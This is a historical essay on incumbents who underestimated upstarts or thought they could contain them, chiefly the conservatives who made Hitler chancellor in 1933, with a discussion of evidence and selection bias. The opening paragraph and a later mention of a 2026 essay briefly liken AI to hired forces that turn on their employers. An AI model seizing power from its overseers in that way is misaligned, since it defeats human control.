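# Incumbents who underestimated upstarts or believed they could control them

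## What counts as misjudging an upstart

People in power have sometimes lost it to a rival they dismissed as too weak to matter, or to one they let in because they expected to keep it in check. Kings have lost thrones to soldiers they hired, and elected politicians have lost parliaments to demagogues they brought into government. Some writers expect the same with artificial intelligence. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, speaking at Davos, compared it to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a fifth-century British king brought in to fight his enemies, and who then took over the country.

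An *incumbent* is a person, group, firm or government that holds power when a rival begins to rise. An *upstart* is an actor that starts with much less power than the incumbents and later rivals or replaces them. A *containment plan* is the specific set of arrangements (posts, vetoes, troops, contracts) by which incumbents expect to restrain an upstart, not just a general confidence that they are in charge.

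### Four ways to let a rival in

*How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) argues that the elites who opened the way to Hitler, Mussolini, Getúlio Vargas in Brazil, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela all believed that inviting the outsider into power would contain him. The book's account of Chávez does not quite fit this claim. It says that Rafael Caldera, a former president, took Chávez for a passing fad, as did most of the Venezuelan elite. If Caldera expected Chávez to fade, he had no reason to contain him. Chávez, a junior officer, led a failed coup in February 1992, and that same night Caldera, whose career was in decline, gave a speech in congress taking up the rebels' cause. The speech revived his career. He won the presidency in 1993 and dropped all charges against Chávez the next year, as he had promised in the campaign. Chávez won the presidency in December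 1998.

Caldera's error, on this account, was *misjudged capability*, which means thinking an upstart is weaker or slower to grow than it is. *Misjudged control* means wrongly believing that one's means of restraining an upstart will hold. The usual example is Franz von Papen, who helped to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and assured doubters that the conservatives would soon have him cornered. Incumbents can overrate their controls even when they rate the upstart very highly, and often want to use its mass following.

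In a *knowing gamble*, the incumbents recognise the danger but admit or tolerate the upstart anyway because the alternatives look worse. The deputies of the Centre Party, Germany's main Catholic party, came close to this when they voted for the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933. The Act gave Hitler full legislative and executive powers for four years, including the power to alter the constitution. That morning their colleague Heinrich Brüning, chancellor until the year before, had told them that no one had ever asked anything so monstrous of a parliament.

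A fourth possibility is that nobody deceived the incumbents, who either shared the upstart's aims or had stopped believing in their own system. The political scientist Adam Przeworski read the fall of the Communist governments in 1989 somewhat like this. He wrote that party bureaucrats no longer believed their own speeches, and that people must believe in something before they will shoot to defend it.

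People can interpret the same event in several of these ways. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), and again in a shorter essay in Politika, *Abdication and political collapse*, the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff describes three explanations that participants and historians have given for the March 1933 vote, all of which he thinks fail. Some blame constraint (the deputies had no choice), some blame miscalculation (they did not understand what they were doing), and some blame what he calls ideological collusion (they half agreed with it).

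He cites the Social Democrats as evidence against constraint, since they were more exposed to Nazi violence than the Centre was and all 94 of their deputies who could attend still voted no. His evidence against collusion is the evident misery of the Centre deputies. Three of them, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, spoke against the bill in the party's afternoon meeting. Another, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote to Brüning four days after the vote that the decision had been among the hardest of his life.

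Ermakoff himself attributes the party's decision to *collective alignment*, in which members of a group settle on a course by watching what their peers seem ready to do. Ludwig Kaas, the party's chairman, told the meeting that no one could bear the responsibility of an isolated vote, so the party had to vote as one. Collective alignment complicates the label "knowing gamble" because, although the party as a whole knew the danger and accepted it, some of its members may have considered little beyond what other deputies were about to do.

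### Beliefs at the time

To tell these possibilities apart, one has to know what the incumbents believed when they decided, what evidence they had for those beliefs at the time, what dissenters told them, and what else they could have done.

The historian Barbara Tuchman set a similar standard in *The March of Folly*, her study of governments that acted against their own interests. She counted a policy as folly only if people saw it as counter-productive at the time, "not merely by hindsight", and a feasible alternative existed, according to Naked Capitalism's *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (2022). The New York Review of Books noted that she also considered only the acts of groups, which would exclude Caldera, though he is as good an example as any. Her first condition needs to distinguish who foresaw the harm, because incumbents may have misjudged an upstart if only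 their critics foresaw it, but were gambling if they foresaw it themselves and went ahead.

The question about alternatives excludes cases in which the incumbents could do nothing, because they had no choice to misjudge. But having an alternative does not necessarily mean it would have worked. The Social Democrats showed that deputies could vote against the Enabling Act in March 1933, but not that doing so would have helped, since the Act passed anyway.

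Dissenters' warnings call for similar caution, because somebody warns against almost every large decision, and after a disaster historians look for the person who was right. A warning is stronger evidence of misjudgment if it reached the people deciding and gave reasons they could have checked.

What incumbents said years later is the weakest evidence of what they believed. Oskar Farny, a Centre Party deputy in 1933, had to fill in a questionnaire after the war as part of denazification, the programme for removing Nazis from public life. He answered that no one in 1933 knew which direction Hitler would take, and that no one could have imagined what sort of liar the people had fallen to. Ermakoff compared this with the record from the weeks before the vote. On 12 February Eugen Bolz, prime minister of Württemberg and a Centre deputy, had attacked the Nazi doctrine that the state may do anything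 and the individual means nothing. In early March Kaas told an audience in Cologne that his party would never tolerate a one-party monopoly. Around the same time, the party prepared a four-page memo for its cadres, marked strictly confidential, on the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and on rumours that the Centre would be next.

The memo is the best evidence among these documents because it was confidential and so wasn't written to win votes. Public statements about opponents before the 5 March election may have been. Ermakoff concludes that the miscalculation argument lacks credibility, and he is surely right about the Nazis' aims. His documents are slightly less conclusive about whether deputies believed Hitler could be controlled, since a deputy could know exactly what Hitler wanted and still hope that someone would stop him.

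Farny had an obvious motive to claim ignorance, because knowledge was incriminating in a denazification file. Papen had a stronger motive when he described the winter of 1932–33 as a defendant at Nuremberg, in testimony that Harvard Law School has put online. *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting*, published by German History in Documents and Images, is the host's account of the Cologne meeting at which Papen and Hitler began to negotiate, but it too dates from after the war. Caldera's best-known explanation of his own conduct has the same weakness. Like Farny, he attributed the error to everyone, saying years after Chávez became president that "Nobody thought that Mr. Chávez had even the remotest chance of becoming president."

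Experiments on hindsight have found that people who know how a story ended tend to misremember what they had expected, so even honest accounts can be wrong. Ermakoff adds that "choice determines misjudgment": people who have given in look for beliefs that make giving in reasonable, and play down whatever does not fit. If he is right, a sincere letter written in the month after a decision can already mislead, and the documents to trust are those written before it. Critics' memoirs deserve the same suspicion, because a politician who voiced a slight doubt at the time may later remember it as a firm prediction.

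### The upstarts nobody remembers

Most of the cases above ended in disaster, which is why people still talk about them. Studying only such cases is called *selection on the outcome*, and it hides how often the same choice ended well. Such cases don't show the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including the forgotten ones.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose incumbents share power with 100 upstarts. Ten escape the incumbents' control and historians write books about them, while the other ninety serve out their time in some ministry and are forgotten. Now suppose a researcher goes through the archives for all 100 and sorts the incumbents by how confident they had been of their control.

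| Invented figures | Broke loose (remembered) | Stayed contained (forgotten) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents confident | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Incumbents doubtful | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The ten books can't show whether overconfidence makes incumbents more likely to lose control, because they leave out the incumbents who kept it. Nine of the ten books are about confident incumbents, but the full table shows the same 10% risk for both groups: 9 of the 90 confident incumbents lost control, as did 1 of the 10 doubtful ones. If 40 confident and 50 doubtful incumbents had kept control instead, the ten books would be the same, but the risk would be 9 in 49 for the confident (about 18%) and 1 in 51 for the doubtful (about 2%).

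Losing control to an upstart does not prove that an incumbent misjudged the risk. If 100 incumbents each correctly put the chance of losing control at one in ten, about ten of them would still lose it. An incumbent who kept control may also have misjudged the risk badly.

A low base rate doesn't make the gamble wise either. Suppose that, compared with keeping the upstart out, the incumbent gains B if an admitted upstart stays contained and loses L if it breaks loose. With a one-in-ten chance of breaking loose, admission is worthwhile on average only if 0.9B is greater than 0.1L, that is, if L is less than nine times B. For an incumbent who could lose office, property and perhaps life, L may be well above that.

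The bias occurs in real research. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should also worry scholars who want only to explain a particular case, such as Weimar, and not to generalise. The invented table suggests one reason. To say that confidence brought down a particular incumbent, one needs some idea of whether confident incumbents fall more often than others.

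Cases selected for their outcome can show that something is possible and how it happens, but not how often. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay on the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists ten hired forces or contractors that turned on their employers or outgrew them, from Rome's Praetorian Guard to Microsoft in its dealings with IBM. Miller says he chose precedents in which serious harm had already occurred, so the list can't be used to estimate how many palace guards served loyally until they retired.

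Levitsky and Ziblatt also rely mainly on cases that ended in disaster, though they name Belgium, Britain, Costa Rica and Finland as democracies that kept their demagogues out. In one passage they do give a full count for one region and period. Voters in Peru, Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia chose fifteen presidents from 1990 to 2012. Five of the winners were populists from outside the political establishment, and every one of them weakened democratic institutions. This is a small sample from four neighbouring countries, and it includes elected outsiders whether or not an insider had helped them.

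Including more cases can give quite a different picture. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, looks at democracies in general, including the many that never broke down, and reaches a "generally positive" prognosis, especially for rich industrial countries. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns what populist outsiders do once in office rather than how often democracies end. Neither measures how often upstarts admitted on similar terms escaped control, which an incumbent deciding whether to admit a particular upstart would want to know.

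People rarely call anyone an upstart until their rise is well under way, so the word tends to leave out those who failed early. A fair count has to include actors who looked like possible rivals but never rose.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Minutes, letters and diaries from a single case are the best evidence of what incumbents believed and the only real way to tell a misjudgment from a gamble, but they can't show how often incumbents misjudge upstarts. Comparisons that include successful containment bring back a few of these often-forgotten cases, but a researcher can choose a pair that supports the desired conclusion. Gisselquist says in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing their cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards.

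Datasets can supply base rates for the outcomes they code, but they seldom record what the incumbents thought. They may therefore show how often leaders escape the control of the people who installed them without showing whether those people expected it. Company histories add many incumbents, some with good internal records. However, the stakes differ because a firm that takes over a market cannot normally abolish the courts or arrest its competitors.

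Researchers can use a formal model to work out whether a well-informed, careful incumbent might still admit an upstart that later proves impossible to remove. If so, the outcome alone doesn't prove that an incumbent was foolish. Researchers must again turn to the archives to find out whether any actual incumbent reasoned like the one in the model.

Unlike historians, experimenters can assign people at random to different conditions and see what changes their judgment. This gives them a clearer view of cause and effect, but in a less realistic setting. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module* points out that laboratory researchers usually have to take whoever is willing or required to take part. Those participants are in a very different position from a president trying to save a party.

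## Germany, 1932–1934: the conservatives who put Hitler in office

Five conservatives had the most to do with Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933. Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal of the First World War, had been president since 1925 and was now 85. Franz von Papen, a former cavalry officer with almost no party support, was chancellor from June to November 1932. He owed the post to General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's chief political operator, who replaced him in December. Alfred Hugenberg, a newspaper and film magnate, led the German National People's Party (DNVP), the main party of the old right. General Werner von Blomberg became Hitler's defence minister.

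These men mattered so much because parliament had almost stopped working. Since 1930 chancellors had governed without a majority, using emergency decrees that the president signed under Article 48 of the constitution. The Reichstag could still cancel the decrees or vote a chancellor out, and in September 1932 it voted no confidence in Papen by 512 to 42.

In the election of July 1932 the Nazis won 37% of the vote and 230 of 608 seats, which made them by far the largest party. In November they fell to 33% and 196 of 584 seats. A conservative could conclude from the second result that the movement had peaked and would settle for less. But Hitler, whom the conservatives had offered the vice-chancellorship in August, became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

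### Taming by office

Even before Papen, Schleicher hoped that holding office would tame the Nazis. As Beck and Jones explain in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, he thought that responsibility would deprive the Nazis of the advantages of opposition and make them more moderate, as it had the Social Democrats. He also expected the Nazis' followers to give the conservatives the popular backing they needed to rewrite the constitution. The army also saw the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, as a pool of future recruits. The Social Democrats were a poor precedent because they had wanted parliamentary government, whereas Hitler told a crowd in July 1932 that his goal was to sweep Germany's thirty parties away.

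The conservatives began with smaller concessions. Papen's government lifted a ban on the SA and called the July election in return for Hitler's toleration. On 20 July Papen deposed the Social Democratic-led government of Prussia by emergency decree and took charge of the state as Reich commissioner. Prussia held about three-fifths of the German population, and its police had been the strongest force the republic's defenders controlled. On 13 August Papen and Schleicher offered Hitler the vice-chancellorship, but he turned it down and demanded to be chancellor.

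Hindenburg refused. According to minutes taken that day by Otto Meissner, the head of the president's office, Hindenburg told Hitler that he could not answer to God, his conscience and the fatherland for giving all power to one party, especially one so intolerant of people who disagreed with it. When Hitler tried again in November, Meissner replied on the president's behalf that a presidential cabinet under Hitler would inevitably turn into a party dictatorship. Hindenburg had thus accurately described the danger two months before he appointed Hitler.

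Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant who argued the deposed Prussian government's case in court, thought Papen and Schleicher's approach was incompetent but not malicious. In *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen* (1967), he wrote that they attacked only the left, ignored the constitution wherever it got in their way, and so brought about the total Nazi power they had wanted to avoid. Brecht had good reason to judge Papen more harshly, so his view that Papen did not intend this result carries some weight.

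### Schleicher, Strasser and the question of force

Papen fell because the army would not back him. He wanted to dissolve the Reichstag, put off new elections beyond the sixty days that the constitution allowed, and rule under martial law. On 2 December Eugen Ott, an officer on Schleicher's staff, told the cabinet that, judging by an army war game, the troops could not keep order against Nazis and Communists at once. This conclusion also helped Schleicher replace Papen, so it's hard to know how far to trust it. Hindenburg gave in and made Schleicher chancellor.

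Schleicher hoped to bring the Nazis in through Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation and was reputed to lead its moderates. Strasser resigned his party offices on 8 December, and no revolt followed.

Schleicher's contemporaries and later historians disagree about what he was attempting. In *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*, an affidavit for the American investigators at Nuremberg, Meissner (1945) stated that Schleicher had hoped to split the party with Strasser's help, and that Hitler was so bitter about this that he would never work with Schleicher. Jones argues that Schleicher instead wanted Strasser to stay and strengthen the moderates, so that the whole party would join a government under someone other than Hitler. Strasser's resignation would have ruined either plan, so it doesn't show which one Schleicher had. Meissner was describing another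 man's intentions thirteen years later, and Jones's reading fits better with Schleicher's theory that office would moderate the Nazis. In both accounts, Schleicher overestimated what Strasser could do against Hitler.

In mid-January, according to Meissner, Schleicher asked Hindenburg for emergency powers and a long suspension of the Reichstag, much the same policy he had opposed when Papen proposed it. Hindenburg doubted that it was constitutional. *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, by the historians Eberhard Kolb and Wolfram Pyta, covers these emergency plans at length, under a heading on whether a state of emergency could have been a rescue. A state of emergency would have meant a military dictatorship for some time, and nobody knows whether the army would have held together.

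### Four weeks in January

Papen wanted revenge on Schleicher and his old job back. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at the Cologne house of the banker Kurt von Schröder. After the war Papen said he had gone there to persuade Hitler to join Schleicher's government. But in a sworn account in German History in Documents and Images, Schröder said that Papen had asked for the meeting in about the second week of December, and that he proposed a government of conservatives and Nazis with himself and Hitler at its head.

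According to Schröder, Hitler replied that Papen's followers could serve as ministers under him if they supported his policy, which included removing all Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. The two men then reached an agreement in principle. Schröder had sympathised with the Nazis and arranged the meeting, so his account also reflects badly on himself, which makes it easier to believe. If it is accurate, Papen heard much of Hitler's programme nearly four weeks before Hitler became chancellor and kept negotiating.

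On 9 January Papen began to keep Hindenburg informed of the contacts with Hitler. Meissner swore in 1945 that the president still knew nothing of them in mid-January, but he was probably protecting his old employer and himself. His account of how Hindenburg changed his mind is more useful. The president wanted Papen back as chancellor and hesitated over Hitler until the end of the month. Papen won him over by arguing that the ministers from the other right-wing parties would restrain Hitler, and by warning that a Nazi revolt and civil war were likely if they missed this chance.

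Blomberg was also pushing in the same direction, as was Elard von Oldenburg-Januschau, an old friend of the president's and a fellow landowner. Farmers' leaders were complaining about Schleicher's agricultural policy, and a scandal over subsidies to the large eastern estates was embarrassing Hindenburg's class. In mid-January the Nazis put enormous effort into an election in the tiny state of Lippe and took almost 40% of the vote, which helped to hide how badly they had done in November.

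The president's son and adjutant, Oskar, had opposed the Nazis. Benjamin Hett's *The Death of Democracy* records that insiders called Oskar "the son not foreseen in the constitution". On the evening of 22 January he and Meissner went by taxi, for secrecy, to Joachim von Ribbentrop's house, where Hitler took Oskar into another room for about an hour. Meissner never learned what they discussed. On the way home Oskar said only that it could not be helped and that the Nazis had to come into the government. Papen also gave up his own claim to the chancellorship there that evening.

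The next day, according to The Weimar Republic's chronology *January 1933*, Hindenburg refused to let Schleicher dissolve the Reichstag without new elections. Schleicher could not win a confidence vote and resigned on 28 January. On the 29th Papen settled terms with Hitler and his lieutenant Hermann Göring. Papen now learned that Hitler meant to call another election and then have the Reichstag pass an enabling act.

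Hugenberg saw the danger in an election and opposed one until the last morning. Rumours that Schleicher was about to launch a putsch hurried everyone along. Hugenberg gave way after Hitler promised him that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the voters decided, and Hindenburg swore the government in.

### The containment plan

The promise to Hugenberg was one of several arrangements meant to restrain Hitler. Nobody seems to have written them down together as a plan, and Beck and Jones ask whether the conservatives had a coordinated strategy or only a series of haphazard measures.

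| Arrangement on 30 January 1933 | What the conservatives expected from it |
|---|---|
| Only three Nazis in the cabinet (Hitler, Wilhelm Frick at the interior ministry and Göring without a ministry), with decisions by majority | They could outvote Hitler |
| Papen as vice-chancellor and Reich commissioner for Prussia | They would run the largest state and supervise Göring, its acting interior minister |
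| Papen's right to attend every meeting between Hitler and Hindenburg | Hitler could not work on the old man alone |
| Hindenburg's power to refuse decrees and dismiss the chancellor | They could get rid of Hitler as they had got rid of Schleicher |
| Hindenburg as supreme commander, with Blomberg, his own choice, at the defence ministry | The army would stay out of Nazi hands |
| Hugenberg in charge of economics and agriculture, in the Reich and in Prussia | The conservatives would control economic policy |
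| Hitler's promise not to change the cabinet after the election | A Nazi victory would not cost them their posts |

Accounts differ on whether Hitler's initial cabinet had eight or nine conservatives. Ullrich (2017), in *Adolf Hitler*, counts nine. The counts probably differ because the justice ministry was vacant when the cabinet was sworn in, and its conservative minister took office shortly afterwards.

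The plan had some basis. Hindenburg had parted with three chancellors, Brüning, Papen and Schleicher, in eight months, so a chancellor must have looked like someone the president could remove at will. The historian Ralf Zerback, in *Triumph der Gewalt*, treats the struggle between the conservatives and the Nazis as still open on 30 January 1933. He reads the official photograph as an unintended comment on that struggle, because the conservatives meant to "frame" the Nazis by outnumbering them but failed to frame them even in the picture.

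But the plan relied heavily on the number of posts the conservatives held. The German states ran their own police, so a single post in Prussia carried as much power as several Reich ministries. The plan also depended on President Hindenburg, who was 85, and made no provision for his death. Finally, it assumed that the conservatives would want to stop Hitler while they still could.

### How the restraints failed

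The conservatives' assumption that they could control Hitler proved wrong within a week. On 4 February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree restricting the press and public meetings, based on a draft prepared under Papen the previous November. A majority of the cabinet could have objected, but its members did not want to protect the Communist and Social Democratic newspapers the decree targeted.

Papen was formally Göring's superior in Prussia, but Göring seldom consulted him. During February, Göring replaced police chiefs, told the police to support the SA and to use their guns freely against enemies of the state, and enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, mostly from the SA and the SS. Papen had made this much easier by deposing the Prussian government the summer before. In April Göring became prime minister of Prussia, and Papen lost even his formal authority there.

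On the night of 27 February the Reichstag building burned. Papen joined Hitler at the fire and agreed with him that it was the signal for a Communist uprising. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended the basic rights in the constitution and let the Reich government take over the powers of the states. In March the Nazis used the decree to seize the states they did not yet control. Beck and Jones report that the Bavarian People's Party, the Catholic party that governed Bavaria, tried to negotiate in Berlin for a peaceful transfer of power but met only delays, while SA men attacked its ministers and councillors.

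Most historians consider the February measures more important than the Enabling Act, as Stibbe (2024) notes in *Ein Tag im März. Das Ermächtigungsgesetz und der Untergang der Weimarer Republik*, a review of a book on the Act. They were clearly more important for the left, because the authorities had banned many of its newspapers and meetings and arrested many of its politicians before the Act passed, although the Social Democrats could still speak and vote against it. Hindenburg signed both February decrees. With his consent, the presidential power that was supposed to restrain Hitler had become Hitler's chief instrument.

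In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 44% of the vote and 288 of 647 seats, so they still formally needed the 52 deputies of Hugenberg's DNVP for a majority. But the police were arresting the 81 Communist deputies or driving them into hiding, and the Nazis held more than half of the remaining 566 seats. The DNVP had cheered the persecution of the Communists, and so had helped to make its own votes unnecessary.

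An enabling act changed the constitution, so it needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. The Reichstag met on 23 March in a Berlin opera house, with SA men in the corridors. The government needed 359 of the 538 votes cast, and the Nazis and the DNVP had 340 deputies between them. The Centre and several small parties also voted for the Act, which passed by 444 to 94. Kaas, the Centre's leader, had asked Hitler for a letter confirming his promises to the Catholics, but it never arrived. According to Beck and Jones's summary of his chapter on Kaas, the historian Martin Menke thinks Kaas supported the Act partly from fear of Nazi violence and partly because he believed that all national-minded forces should unite. Ermakoff, as already described, explains the vote by what the deputies expected of one another.

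The Act did more damage to the conservatives' own plan than the February decrees had. It let the chancellor, instead of the president, sign laws made by the cabinet. Hitler therefore no longer needed presidential decrees, and Hindenburg's power to withhold his signature, which Papen had counted on, no longer mattered much. The cabinet soon stopped discussing anything serious, so its conservative majority was of little use either. The remaining checks on Hitler were the army and the president's power to dismiss him. As a safeguard, the Act would lapse if another government replaced the present one.

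Hugenberg could have tested that clause. In a memorandum to a conference in London in June 1933, he asked for the return of German colonies in Africa and for land for settlement elsewhere. This embarrassed the government, and his conservative colleagues did not defend him. Meanwhile, police and SA men were raiding his party's organisations. He resigned at the end of the month, and the DNVP dissolved itself. The cabinet that Hitler had promised to keep unchanged had lasted five months. The resignation gave the conservatives some grounds for arguing that the government of 30 January no longer existed and that the Act had therefore expired, but Hindenburg accepted the resignation and nobody in power pursued the argument.

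Army officers were worried by Ernst Röhm, the SA leader, who wanted to merge his men and the regular troops into a "people's army". On 17 June 1934 Papen gave a speech at the University of Marburg, written by his aide Edgar Jung, in which he attacked talk of a second revolution and called for a conservative one. He had not arranged support from Hindenburg or the generals beforehand. Faced with the speech and the army's impatience, Hitler struck at both the SA leadership and his conservative critics between 30 June and 2 July. SS men shot Röhm, Strasser, Schleicher and Schleicher's wife. They also shot Jung and Papen's secretary, Herbert von Bose, while Papen was under house arrest with his telephone cut off.

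Blomberg publicly thanked Hitler, although two generals were among the dead. The army had got the end it wanted to the SA as a rival. By then Hindenburg was dying, and on 1 August the cabinet passed a law merging the presidency with the chancellorship on his death. He died the next day, and Blomberg had the soldiers swear an oath to Hitler personally. Decrees published on 1 and 2 August carry Papen's signature as vice-chancellor. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*, Papen admitted that his name was there but blamed a mistake or a forgery.

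### Where the famous quotations come from

Two remarks have made Papen the best-known example of someone who wrongly believed he could control an upstart. In one, he answers a critic of the new cabinet with "We have hired him." Historians usually take this from the 1951 memoirs of Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, who was finance minister under Papen and stayed in the post under Hitler until 1945. A court at Nuremberg later convicted him. He was in a position to hear the remark, but it also suited him to attribute the misjudgment to someone else.

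The other is the boast that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner "that he'll squeak". German History in Documents and Images prints it under the cabinet photograph as something that Papen "was heard saying", without a source. It comes from Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner who had tried to talk Papen out of the deal. His account appeared in a journal in 1959, fourteen years after the Nazis executed him. He therefore wrote it before the post-war trials and the memoirs that followed them, which makes it the better evidence of the two, although it is still the word of a single opponent.

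The day after the appointment, Hugenberg supposedly told Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig, that he had just done the stupidest thing of his life. The story reached print in 1954, in Gerhard Ritter's biography of Goerdeler, whom the Nazis had executed. The remark is hard to reconcile with what Hugenberg did next. *Sounds familiar…* recounts that he called himself an "economic dictator", purged ministries, dismantled workers' rights and cut his own employees' wages by 10%. He may have been dismayed briefly, but he didn't act as if he regretted the bargain until it started to go against him.

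Ryback writes in *The Oligarchs Who Came to Regret Supporting Hitler* that an associate warned Hugenberg he would one night be running through the ministry gardens in his underwear to escape arrest. The associate was apparently Theodor Duesterberg, a leader of the conservative veterans' league, who told the story in a 1949 book. By Duesterberg's account, Hugenberg went through the safeguards in the same conversation (Hindenburg as president and commander, Papen as vice-chancellor, himself in charge of the economy) and concluded that the conservatives were boxing Hitler in. This is the fullest statement of the plan from one of its makers, but it comes from a postwar account by a critic who was also describing his own foresight.

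The most quoted warning to Hindenburg about Hitler is probably an invention. General Erich Ludendorff, who had commanded the German army with Hindenburg in the First World War and marched with Hitler in the failed putsch of 1923, is said to have written to the president at the time of Hitler's appointment that this "accursed man" would cast the Reich into the abyss. Gruchmann (1999) called the letter a legend in the subtitle of *Ludendorffs "prophetischer" Brief an Hindenburg vom Januar/Februar 1933*. The wording seems to go back to the memoirs that Hans Frank, Hitler's governor in occupied Poland, wrote in his cell at Nuremberg. The letter sounded plausible because Ludendorff had fallen out with both Hitler and Hindenburg by 1933, but it shouldn't count as evidence that anyone warned the president.

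The terms of the bargain are better evidence of misjudged control than any of these sayings, and without the sayings, the terms are the main evidence. The conservatives insisted on a right to attend the chancellor's meetings with the president and on a promise about the cabinet's membership. They would have had no reason to do so unless they distrusted Hitler and expected these safeguards to work.

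Outsiders with no reason to flatter the conservatives also believed they were in control. The Communist daily *Red Banner* said that Hugenberg, not Hitler, was in charge, and the left-wing weekly *Die Weltbühne* called the government "Hitler, Hugenberg & Co." *Worth pondering, unfortunately* (2017), a reprint of Ullrich's article, reports that Nikolaus Sieveking, who worked at an economic archive in Hamburg, thought it childish to treat the appointment as a sensation. Some of these observers misjudged Hitler's capability because they took him for a front man. Papen and Hugenberg had less excuse for that mistake, because they were trying to acquire his mass following.

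### Miscalculation, shared aims or pressure

Many historians describe the appointment as an avoidable blunder by a few people. Henry Turner argued in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* that the Nazi party was close to collapse until the Cologne meeting, and that Schleicher could still have prevented a Hitler government after it if he had acted. Hans Mommsen wrote of conservative elites who let themselves be duped into thinking they could control Hitler. Ullrich believes people could hardly have underestimated Hitler's thirst for power more grossly. In *Takeover* (2024), Ryback set out to tell the story of the last six months before the appointment "as it was reported and perceived at the time", as The New York Review of Books quotes him, which helps guard against hindsight.

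This view explains January well, but it is less convincing for February and March, when the conservatives could see what was happening and still had most of their safeguards. Beck and Jones ask whether the elites were more interested in accommodating the new regime than in containing it, and much of what Papen did suggests accommodation. He had planned an authoritarian constitution himself. In March 1933 he freed five SA men convicted of murdering a Communist labourer, and he backed Hitler's plan to destroy the Centre, his own former party. Like the Communists reading about "Hitler, Hugenberg & Co.", he may have seen this as a conservative government carrying out conservative policies with the help of some rough men.

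The conservatives shared aims with Hitler and also misjudged their control over him, and the shared aims probably made the misjudgment worse. They did not test their power to restrain him when they approved of his measures. By the time he turned on them, the free press, the opposition parties and the independent state governments, any of which might have helped them, were already gone.

Historians also disagree about how much big business helped the Nazis grow strong. Turner played down its role. In *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, Schoenbach argues that coal firms played a key role in supporting and financing the Nazis from 1926 to 1933, and that Turner profoundly misjudged this. Schoenbach uses archives that were closed or only partly open to earlier scholars. Peter Hayes, in the volume that Beck and Jones edited, finds that Hitler's appointment surprised most business leaders,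 who then quickly fell into line. Both findings may be right, because a few coal magnates could have paid for the party's rise while most other business leaders had no part in the January deal.

Some historians explain Hitler's appointment by longer-term structural pressures. Fritz Fischer pointed to an alliance of elites that lasted from the Kaiser's time to Hitler's, and Hans-Ulrich Wehler to the survival of pre-industrial elites and the weakness of the liberal middle class. Beck and Jones deny that any of this made the appointment inevitable. Peter Longerich makes a more modest argument in his biography of Hitler, that Nazi votes had left Hindenburg's circle with military dictatorship as the only alternative to appointing him. Hoyer (2025), in *What drove the German housewife to vote for Hitler?*, makes a related complaint that Ullrich's recent book on the end of the republic concentrates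 on the politicians at the top and barely considers what choices ordinary people had.

Such pressure limited the conservatives' choices but did not force them to put Hitler in office. Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor in August 1932, when the Nazis were at their strongest, then appointed him in January 1933, after they had lost two million votes. The conservatives could instead have backed a dictatorship under Schleicher, though they could not have known whether it would lead to civil war, as the war game suggested, or give the Nazi party time to fall apart.

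For most of 1932, Schleicher misjudged how well he could control the Nazis. He believed that holding office would moderate them and that he could manage them through Strasser. By the last months of the republic, according to Beck and Jones, he firmly opposed making Hitler chancellor. The rival he underestimated was Papen, the protégé he had put into office and then removed.

Papen is the clearest case of misjudged control, even if we disregard his two famous remarks. He knew on 29 January about the planned election and enabling act, and the number of conservative ministers still reassured him. Hugenberg's decision was closer to a knowing gamble. He had told Hindenburg in November that he had serious objections to Hitler, and he saw why an election was dangerous, but he went ahead in return for two ministries and a promise.

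Hindenburg is harder to classify. Older accounts often treated him as a confused old man controlled by his advisers, but research since about 2000 has used many more documents and thoroughly revised that picture, according to *Wandelnde Bewertung Paul von Hindenburg* (2012). Wolfram Pyta's biography presents him as making the main decisions himself. He had predicted a party dictatorship in November 1932, so he did not misjudge Hitler's aims. If Meissner is right, Papen persuaded him that the other ministers would restrain Hitler and that refusing to appoint him might mean civil war. The appointment was then partly a misjudgment about control and partly a knowing gamble. Hindenburg's later conduct suggests that he also approved of much of what followed.

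Blomberg was one of those nobody deceived. He worked for Hitler's appointment and put the army's interests first, and for some years he had little reason to feel cheated. In 1938 Hitler dismissed him and took command of the armed forces himself.

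## Russia, 1917–1929: the rivals of the Bolsheviks and of Stalin

The liberals and moderate socialists who governed Russia in 1917 never offered the Bolsheviks an office, whereas Papen and Hugenberg gave Hitler one and expected to control him. They jailed many Bolsheviks in July, freed them in August when the government needed help against a general, and lost power to them in October. German leaders had gambled on the Bolsheviks that spring by letting Lenin travel home across Germany. In the 1920s several leading Bolsheviks misjudged their colleague Joseph Stalin, who had defeated all of them by the end of 1929.

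Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1917, thirteen days behind the Western one, so the October Revolution of 25 October took place on 7 November by the Western calendar.

### A government without soldiers

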